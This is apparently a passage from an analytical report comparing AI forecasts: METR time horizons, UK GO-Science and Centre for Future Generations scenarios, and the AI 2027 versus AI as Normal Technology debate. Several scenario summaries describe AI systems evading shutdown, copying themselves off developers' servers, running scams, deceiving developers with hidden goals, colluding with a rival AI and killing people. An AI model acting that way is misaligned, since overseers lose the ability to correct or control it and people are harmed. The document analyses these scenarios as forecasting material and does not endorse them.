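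| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | Over a month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day |

The horizons grow at such different rates that driving, which starts far ahead of computer use, ends far behind it. Even on the accelerating path, a car drives for only about a day before a person has to intervene.

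These figures are much less reliable than the ones for software. METR mostly had only overall benchmark scores, often without measured human times, and warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy. Going from 1.8 minutes to a month takes more than 14 doublings, a long extrapolation from such data. The short horizon for computer use may also partly reflect poor tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on that benchmark. Fixing the clicks could produce a sudden jump that would be little help in predicting later growth.

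The sixth field, scientific questions, has the longest starting horizon, 741 minutes, but the weakest evidence for it. The best models do almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones. METR points out that when this happens, how long a question takes people doesn't show how hard it is for the model, so a time horizon can't be measured reliably.

### A "relatively arbitrary" 10%

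The accelerating path assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of seven months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, in August 2031. The first *AI 2027* model also assumed that doublings would get 10% shorter, and titotal found the same weakness in it. The published chart does not show the problem because Hobbs and colleagues cut every curve off at a time horizon of one month, beyond which they consider it a poor measure of ability.

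They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and give the dates that other rates would produce, shown in the second column below. The third column shows when the software horizon would pass 43,830 minutes, the length they use for a month.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Accelerating path comes about | Horizon passes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2027 | August 2027 |
| 10% | 2030 | March 2029 |
| 3% | 2034 | February 2030 |
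| 0% | 2037 | August 2030 |

The paper's dates for reaching the accelerating path span ten years, while the dates for a one-month horizon span three. The paper does not state what horizon would count as reaching that path, but its dates fit only if it takes about 20 doublings. Twenty doublings from 137 minutes give a task that would take one person about 270 years, working without sleep. It is hard to say what such a task would be, and it is thousands of times longer than the limit beyond which the paper treats the measure as unreliable.

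The wide range of dates therefore comes as much from this distant threshold as from uncertainty about acceleration. Dropping the 10% delays the date by 17 months if the threshold is one month, and by seven years if it is 20 doublings.

AI's time horizon on software tasks reaches one month by the end of 2030 at every rate in the table, even without acceleration. The continuing and accelerating paths differ mainly in whether AI also learns continually, manages its own goals and interacts well with people. None of the seven trend lines measures those abilities.

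## Scenarios built from several uncertainties at once

The OECD's four paths differ mainly in how capable AI becomes and cover little about who controls it, how widely people use it or whether governments cooperate. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, varied all of these together. This produced too many futures to write up, so GO-Science chose among them using morphological analysis. In this method, an analyst lists the main uncertainties, gives each one a few possible outcomes, forms every combination and then removes those with inconsistent outcomes.

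### From 32 combinations to five stories

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the first set, which officials drew up quickly in 2023 for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. With help from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", factors that are highly important and highly uncertain. These were AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how much people use it and how far countries cooperate. For each factor, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, one outcome is AI that improves gradually and only responds to requests, and the other is an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals.

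Five factors with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team tested these by checking whether pairs of outcomes could occur together. There are 40 pairs of outcomes from different factors, and each appears in eight combinations, so one impossible pair eliminates a quarter of the total. This process left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

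The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, later used the same technique. It asked nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which produce 512 combinations of answers. One question was whether the American and Chinese governments had both launched huge projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Another was whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The think tank rejected the 128 combinations that included the government projects but not the faster research, arguing that governments would be unlikely to make AI such a high security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings.

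That is a judgement about politics, and someone could reasonably disagree. Governments might start racing years before anyone has automated research, because they expect it to arrive.

The British exercise also did not always exclude combinations of outcomes that fitted together poorly. Experts thought that very capable AI fitted best with tight control by large companies, which can afford the compute. Yet one of the five selected scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had the highest possible scores for both capability and open access. In this scenario, open-source developers surprise the big companies by combining several narrow systems into powerful agents. The method removes combinations that nobody can explain, but it can keep an unlikely one if there is a good enough explanation of how it could happen.

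### Six scores for each future

In June 2026, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced the original set of scenarios. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
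| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the text of the scenarios, and the report's chart descriptions differ from them in places. Access covers both how many companies and countries build leading models and how easily everyone else can use them. Security covers whether AI stays under human control and how much harm people deliberately do with it. A high score isn't always good, since a 5 for job displacement means AI mostly replaces workers.

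The ends of each scale are the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, and a security score of 5 still allows for some malicious use.

GO-Science defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. AI reaches that level by 2030 in three of its five scenarios, those with a capability score of 3 or more. GO-Science did not estimate how likely any scenario is, so this is not a 60% forecast. It also advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, since AI could transform society well before reaching it.

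### The same AI in two different worlds

AI has the same abilities in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. By 2030 it writes nearly all code and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. It is about as good as a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks, but it has trouble with open-ended work and with retaining skills it learns after release. It speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

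In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because compute and specialised data run short and current model designs reach their limits. AI companies lose value that year, which holds back British growth for a while but causes no recession. Businesses use AI widely but give it little autonomy, partly because they worry about reliability and legal liability and partly because many voters dislike it. AI agents sometimes delete emails or obey an attacker's instructions. But AI also finds and fixes flaws in software, so cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. Fake media does more lasting damage by eroding trust in news and elections.

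Job losses in Slow Burn are mostly confined to junior and routine roles. The United States keeps a narrow lead over China, which benefits from its energy supply and factories as companies begin to compete on price. Over the 2030s, AI could matter about as much to the economy as information technology did in the 1990s. A new kind of model, possibly built by China, could also end the slowdown suddenly and catch institutions unprepared.

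In Open Frontier, the slowdown comes instead from a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Companies can adapt them cheaply and often give them a lot of autonomy, so productivity grows considerably. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, who usually find new jobs but often at much lower pay.

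Criminals and hostile states use the same models with the safeguards removed, and can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of an AI system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down. China supplies most of the AI used outside the United States and Europe, and the world largely divides into American and Chinese spheres. AI keeps adding to economic growth through the 2030s. Many mid-skilled office workers lose out, but GO-Science leaves open whether total employment would rise or fall.

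The two scenarios show that a government can learn little about unemployment or cyberattacks from a forecast of capability alone. But they differ on all five other scores, so a reader can't tell which difference matters most. To decide whether to restrict open-weight models, a minister would need a version of Open Frontier without the conflict in East Asia. The agents also behave very differently despite having identical abilities, deleting emails in one scenario and evading shutdown in the other. GO-Science points out that open models are harder to monitor, which explains part of this difference.

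### When AI can do most remote work

In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker can, including projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. People still set the AI's overall direction. AI automates a large part of AI research, but shortages of compute and good data increasingly limit the gains.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, people remain involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting many jobs, so unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. But many workers come to depend on AI completely and struggle when it fails. Earlier accidents led developers to make AI much safer and persuaded allied countries to agree on safety standards, although it is hard to confirm that other countries follow them. The economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about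 2.9% a year. Workers might lose their protection later if the laws and customs that keep people involved weaken.

In Transformation Economy, two American companies provide the leading systems that most users rely on. Their AI generally does what its operators intend, though criminals still cause serious harm with open-weight models. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs people can do remotely. Only half the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Because people have less to spend and much of the profit goes abroad, Britain loses nearly all the economic growth advanced AI should have brought. Its access to the best systems may also depend on staying politically close to the United States.

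In the Transformation Economy scenario, society could be split by 2040 between a small, wealthy group of asset owners and a majority in insecure, low-paid work. Large-scale automation of physical jobs also looks increasingly likely by then, and the US government might nationalise the country's AI companies.

The cost of running AI explains much of the difference between these two futures. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI exceeds what power grids and data centres can supply, so companies must choose where to use it. In Transformation Economy, better algorithms and a larger supply of energy and chips make an AI worker much cheaper than a human one. Comparing the cost of an AI agent with the wage for the same job would therefore be a practical way to tell which future is closer.

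In the Take-Off scenario, automated research leads to rapid self-improvement, the feedback loop that models of AI research are built to measure. From 2029, the leading AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It acquired hidden goals during training, including resistance to human control, and it deceives its developers so well that their fixes seem to work. Because the United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War, officials dismiss warnings and give the system control over critical infrastructure.

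In Take-Off, the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. Heavy investment and spending by the rich keep demand high, which is why growth continues here but not in Transformation Economy. A partnership between the American government and leading American companies controls the best models, and Britain loses much of its global influence. In the decade after 2030, growth could reach unprecedented levels, but AI could also use cyberattacks or dangerous science to gain power and, in the most extreme case, threaten human survival.

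### What changed after 2023

Four of the new scenarios have predecessors in the 2023 set.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Companies find new uses for AI even as progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
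| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety is 1, compared with 4 in Knife's Edge |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

The capability scale changed between the 2023 and 2026 versions, so Open Frontier's lower score does not mean that its AI is weaker than in 2023. The bottom of the scale was a system that answers requests under human supervision in 2023, but one that automates many digital tasks in 2026.

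The sixth uncertainty came from splitting one of the original five. The 2023 set had treated the effect on jobs as part of how much people use AI. After comments from reviewers, GO-Science separated the two, which made it possible to describe a world like Augmented Growth, where adoption is high and few workers lose out.

GO-Science deliberately included no largely favourable future in the earlier set. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, and GO-Science had left out new British policies so that departments could test their own. It also showed the five scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. This is unsurprising, since the scenarios concentrated on the risks.

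GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The scenario doesn't entirely follow the rule against including British policy, because its safety standards come from allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. A department that used Augmented Growth to test a proposal for international AI standards would be testing it in a world that already has such standards.

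GO-Science also changed how it treats extreme progress. In 2023, it listed superintelligence as a "wildcard", something possible but not likely by 2030. Take-Off's self-improving AI comes close to that description and is now one of the five main scenarios, which suggests that GO-Science has changed its view of what deserves planning. The new set has no scenario with very advanced AI that people can mostly control. The earlier set had Knife's Edge, which combined the highest capability score with a safety score of 4.

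### Ten endings from a European think tank

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, describes five scenarios ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. The think tank sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

Underneath are the nine yes-or-no questions. Two of them concern automated research and the arms race. The others are:

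- whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks
- whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse
- whether a method exists to keep AI's goals in line with its developer's, even when people can no longer judge its work
- whether America's lead over China is less than a year
- whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others
- whether anyone has released a very large open-weight model
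- whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI

The Centre for Future Generations lists four exclusions like the one for the arms race, which together would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Most of the narrowing therefore came afterwards, when the staff grouped similar combinations and chose the ones they considered most relevant to policy. They then revised the stories with help from 20 outside experts.

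| Scenario | Main events | Two endings | Closest UK scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out and progress levels off | AI becomes a useful everyday tool, or hackers exploit open models | Slow Burn and Open Frontier |
| Big AI | Capable agents make a few American companies dominant | Europe builds a competitor, or American companies cut Europe off | Transformation Economy |
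| Diplomacy | An AI copies itself out of its developer's control, and governments respond | A licensing treaty, or a pause amid growing distrust | Augmented Growth |
| Arms Race | The United States and China run rival state-backed projects | War, or a long rivalry | Part of Take-Off |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | A "cognitive revolution", or loss of control | Take-Off |

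Both sets connect powerful open models with a wave of cyberattacks, and in both an alarming accident makes governments cooperate. In the fastest scenario of each, AI surpasses experts around 2029. But this agreement is weak evidence, because many of the same people were involved. Hamish Hobbs, lead author on the OECD's paths, advised on both the think tank's scenarios and the 2026 British set. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project commented on the think tank's drafts.

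The scenario sets disagree about how to treat job losses. The Centre for Future Generations dropped them from its list of parameters, reasoning that they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. In GO-Science's set, two futures have equally capable AI but job displacement scores of 2 and 4. GO-Science's approach is more convincing because the cost of AI and the amount of work that firms leave to people can explain the difference.

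They also differ on rivalry between states. The think tank ruled out a full arms race before automated research. In Open Frontier, AI has not fully automated research, yet states are escalating cyberwarfare and a conflict in East Asia is limiting the supply of compute. This may not meet the think tank's definition of an arms race, but it shows that severe tension can arise before AI is self-improving.

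The think tank is more hopeful about what cooperation could achieve. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the authorities shut it down. The incident frightens governments into funding joint safety research. In the better ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI models, and six months later they solve the problem of AI with hidden goals. The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries then license advanced AI and tax it at 25%, and the world economy eventually grows by 7% a year. Unlike the scenarios in the 2026 British set, this ending includes AI that is both superhuman and controlled, but it depends on a fast technical breakthrough as well as diplomacy.

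In the Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, whereas GO-Science, writing a year later, places the slowdown after 2028.

The Centre for Future Generations also added numbers to its scenarios. For example, the compute for the largest training run initially grows 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Take-off, before slowing in both. These figures make the scenarios easier to compare, but readers can't use them to test whether a scenario is realistic, because the staff chose them to match it.

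### Coherence and likelihood

Morphological analysis tests whether the parts of a scenario can occur together, which can help a government find contradictions in its plans. For example, a department might assume in one document that two American companies will control the best AI and in another that cheap open models will keep prices low everywhere. Listing the combinations makes planners explain how both could be true.

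Passing this test is only weak evidence that a combination is probable. Thirteen of the 32 combinations passed in 2023, but one of them could be more likely than the other twelve together. Experts then voted for a varied set, which favours unusual futures over several similar ones that might all be more probable.

Excluding a combination, on the other hand, does involve a judgement about likelihood, because planners will then treat its probability as zero. Scenario writers sometimes exclude one only for convenience. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledged that powerful open-weight models might exist without large-scale misuse, but left that future out to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because misuse was more relevant to policy. As a result, powerful open models always lead to disaster in its scenarios.

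People also judge how likely the scenarios are when they use them. GO-Science expects in its key findings that a few companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier. Britain's health department went further when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed highly capable AI and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That helps it prepare for rapid change, but it doesn't test whether a plan that relies on advanced AI would work if the AI arrived late.

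The most important missing combination is very capable AI that few organisations use. In the British set, adoption is 1 or 3 when capability is 1, and 4 or 5 when capability is higher. GO-Science generally assumes that better AI is more reliable, so people trust it and find more uses for it. It accepts that capable AI could still be little used if access is restricted or if laws, habits and public distrust keep it out of workplaces. In that case, GO-Science says, fewer people would lose their jobs.

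Its own evidence suggests that this future is worth a scenario. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees at those firms did. If adoption keeps lagging, AI could reach a capability score of 5 by 2030 while most workplaces still look much as they do in Slow Burn.

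## AI 2027 and its rival, AI as normal technology

The OECD and GO-Science each described several futures, so hardly anything that happens before 2030 could prove a whole set wrong. A single narrative is easier to prove wrong because it specifies dates, causes and actors, such as China stealing an AI model in February 2027.

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, in which an American company automates its own research and within a year has an AI it may not be able to control. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have treated the two works as opposites ever since.

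### Writing one future a few months at a time

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting from the present, with the first period ending in mid-2025. After each period, they asked what would happen next and wrote the following one, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and began again many times. Trends in compute and benchmark scores shaped the early periods. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the result in a more engaging style.

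The team began with no particular ending in mind and arrived at one in which AI kills humanity. It then wrote a more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same premises, which was harder because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad position. The first ending therefore deserves more weight as a forecast, since it is what the team thought would follow from its premises, whereas the second came from looking for a way out.

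### From unreliable agents to a committee vote

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, when AI agents can order a meal or edit a spreadsheet but often bungle the task. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the world's largest data centres and trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 is speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. China has only about 12% of the world's AI compute, and in mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI researchers into one group, led by a company called DeepCent.

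In early 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. In February, Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and American officials begin to treat OpenBrain as a matter of national security.

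In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 codes better than any person by March 2027. The fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to about 50,000 coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because research also needs good ideas and computers to test them on.

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than people at AI research as a whole. Researchers find signs that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It seems to be deceiving them and planning to build a successor that serves its own goals. The news leaks to the press in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only months behind.

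In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to share its goals, and Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals. The American and Chinese AIs are supposed to protect their countries from each other, but they make a deal. Robots take over the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills people with biological weapons because humans are in its way.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it is misaligned. OpenBrain shuts it down, goes back to an older model and trains new ones that reason in readable English. The American government gives OpenBrain its rivals' compute to preserve the country's lead. The resulting superintelligence obeys its operators and negotiates a settlement with China's AI. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the superintelligence.

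### Measurements and guesses

The forecasters had much better evidence for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | Date in the story | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents spread but remain unreliable | Mid-2025 | Trends in benchmark scores |
| OpenBrain trains far larger models | Late 2025 | Trends in compute and spending |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster | Early 2026 | An estimate of something nobody could observe directly |
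| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | An analysis of company security, plus judgement about what China would do |
| Agent-3 makes algorithmic progress four times as fast | March 2027 | Calculations of available compute, plus a guess at the effect |
| Agent-4 deceives its developers | September 2027 | Experiments on much weaker models, plus judgement |
| The committee votes | October 2027 | Judgement, informed by war games |

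AI 2027 warns readers that its forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends trends. In the scenario, AI's contribution to its own development begins to dominate in 2027, and the report says events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than it describes. The changes it describes for that year could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

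The precise figures in AI 2027 can make its later steps look more certain than they are. In its footnotes, AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 needs 4,000 times as much compute as a person to learn the same skills. It estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30, so Agent-4 would need 4 × 10^27. OpenBrain's chips can perform 4 × 10^22 a second, so the training would take about 28 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody could have measured the factor of 4,000 for a system that did not exist. If the true factor were 400,000, the same training would take nearly four months.

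AI 2027 includes other details only to make the story concrete. For example, it specifies the type of contract through which the Pentagon hires OpenBrain, but a footnote says its authors are not at all confident that this type is the most likely one.

### Five steps at 80%

If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a 33% chance of happening (0.8⁵). A reader who finds every step likely may easily make the mistake of thinking the whole story is likely too.

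A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its version required an extra event. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. The leaked memo and the close vote in *AI 2027* may affect readers in the same way.

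Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead in the other direction if each one doesn't assume that the earlier steps have happened. For instance, OpenBrain is much more likely to automate the rest of research if it has already automated coding. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each of the other four has 95%, the chance of the whole story is 65%.

Different events could also lead to the same outcome. OpenBrain could automate its research even if China never stole Agent-2, and another company could do it if OpenBrain failed. The chance that AI escapes human control by 2030 is the total for all the ways it could happen, so it is higher than the chance of this particular scenario. It is therefore also a mistake to dismiss the danger because the scenario is unlikely.

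AI 2027 was presented as one of many possible futures, never as a probable one, and its writers' median dates for AGI were later than the story's. It argues that predictions about AI are often frustratingly vague, and that working through one path in detail exposes questions and connections that a general discussion misses. The detail also lets people check later who was right. Its writers offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios to encourage disagreement.

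This is a good defence of writing such a story, but a reader who has seen only one is still likely to overrate it, and reading a second helps. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain's two closest rivals are only one month behind, which seemed more realistic by early 2026. The smaller gap matters a great deal for the slowdown ending, because a company can stop to examine a suspicious model if it leads by several months but may be overtaken if it leads by only one.

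### Why new technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require new laws, new skills and reorganised firms. At a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave the example of language models leading to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps for themselves.

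A laboratory breakthrough affects most people only after it has gone through all four stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual economic change even if AI's abilities improve very quickly. They give three main reasons.

Organisations are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. The two researchers reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made cases easy to identify in the test data but didn't help catch them early.

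People and firms also change slowly, and with electricity the change took decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Finally, AI has to learn some things from the real world. AlphaZero mastered board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

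### The most cautious users and the least cautious

Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone, and in one survey 76% said they used it for clinical decisions. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to using it.

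Alexander also argues that only three groups need to adopt AI quickly for the *AI 2027* scenario to happen: the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies are unusually good at using AI and face little regulation of their own use of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that people can have access to AI without using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Many doctors who use AI use it to transcribe notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

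Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger evidence about the economy, but Alexander's point about the three groups still holds. Slow adoption by hospitals does not delay an AI company that automates its own research. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will transform most workplaces by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AGI will exist by then.

Alexander's reply about learning from the world is less convincing. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive in 10 to 20 hours, and concludes that self-driving cars took decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that further research could fix this. But a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move. Much of the delay also came from having to prove that the cars rarely make serious mistakes, which a faster learner would still have to do.

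### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence a confused idea. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through tools. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect AI alone to be far ahead on few real tasks. Chess is one such task, because speed decides it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because luck limits how well anyone can do.

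Alexander accepts that luck limits how accurate forecasts can be but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Pundits once seemed to be the best forecasters, then superforecasters beat them, and teams of superforecasters with better tools did better still. He also thinks a word can be useful without an exact definition. "Larger" is an example, since it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is.

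Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this history supports their view, since people improved by using better tools and could use AI in the same way. That is a fair point about people today, but their argument depends on people still having something to add to what AI can do alone. In chess, as their essay notes, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than accept the computer's move.

The disagreement about control follows from this. If AI never gets far ahead of the people who use it, ordinary engineering can keep it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They argue that a dangerously literal or reckless system would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. A deceptive system might do well in those minor jobs,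 but they regard deception as an engineering problem, one where developers have an advantage because they can inspect the system's internals.

The AI Futures Project supports the same measures for AI near human level. It expects them to fail against a much more capable AI, just as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about their staff's loyalty. For the same reason, the group thinks developers have to make sure that a very capable AI has no goal of harming people.

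The two sides also disagree about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem that regulation has solved in industries from meatpacking to aviation. Among self-driving car companies, the careful Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. But they explicitly leave out military AI, so their argument does not address the step in *AI 2027* where the committee is reluctant to stop, in large part because it fears China's military use of AI.

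Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where research is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. Alexander objects that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. He also recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a global pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. He is right that a risk that might be zero can still justify preparation, but how much depends on the harm the precautions themselves could do. Some precautions against superintelligence would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, which is one of the dangers that worry Narayanan and Kapoor most.

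### Eleven points of agreement

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then brought the two groups together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The article, published in November, lists eleven points of agreement.

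The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which both groups define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect people to move to other tasks as AI automates their current ones, and the tasks that remain unautomated to hold back the whole process. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

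They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's median was only a year later. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI's results in mathematics already make that prediction look doubtful.

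On policy, the two sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They wanted AI companies to be more open, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they wanted governments to build their own expertise. They also agreed that rapid, secret gains in AI capability would be dangerous.

Their main remaining disagreement is about how strong AGI would develop. *AI 2027* forecasts that companies will reach it by automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can only develop through long interaction with the real world, which no improvement in a laboratory can replace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They refuse to write a dated scenario of their own, but when the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would be like, they said it would look much like 2025.

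### Self-improvement moves to the centre

The original essay gave AI-driven AI research only a few sentences. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would develop gradually and that outside limits would keep it from leading to superintelligence. In their guide, they conceded that if it did happen, their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong.

They have since given it much more attention. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement.

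They believe most evaluations overstate what AI can do because they use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar finding from Epoch AI. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early test used only one human invention for comparison.

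These failures do not contradict METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. An AI can write code and run experiments for human researchers even if it cannot invent good methods itself. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* has roughly this mix of abilities, with excellent engineering and mediocre research taste, and it triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The story's later acceleration also requires AI to develop good research taste, which Agent-4 has only eight months after Agent-2.

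## Errors that reinforce themselves

*AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop in which each AI helps to build a better one. Errors can feed back in a similar way when a chatbot generates a false claim, somebody posts it online, and the next chatbot is trained on it.

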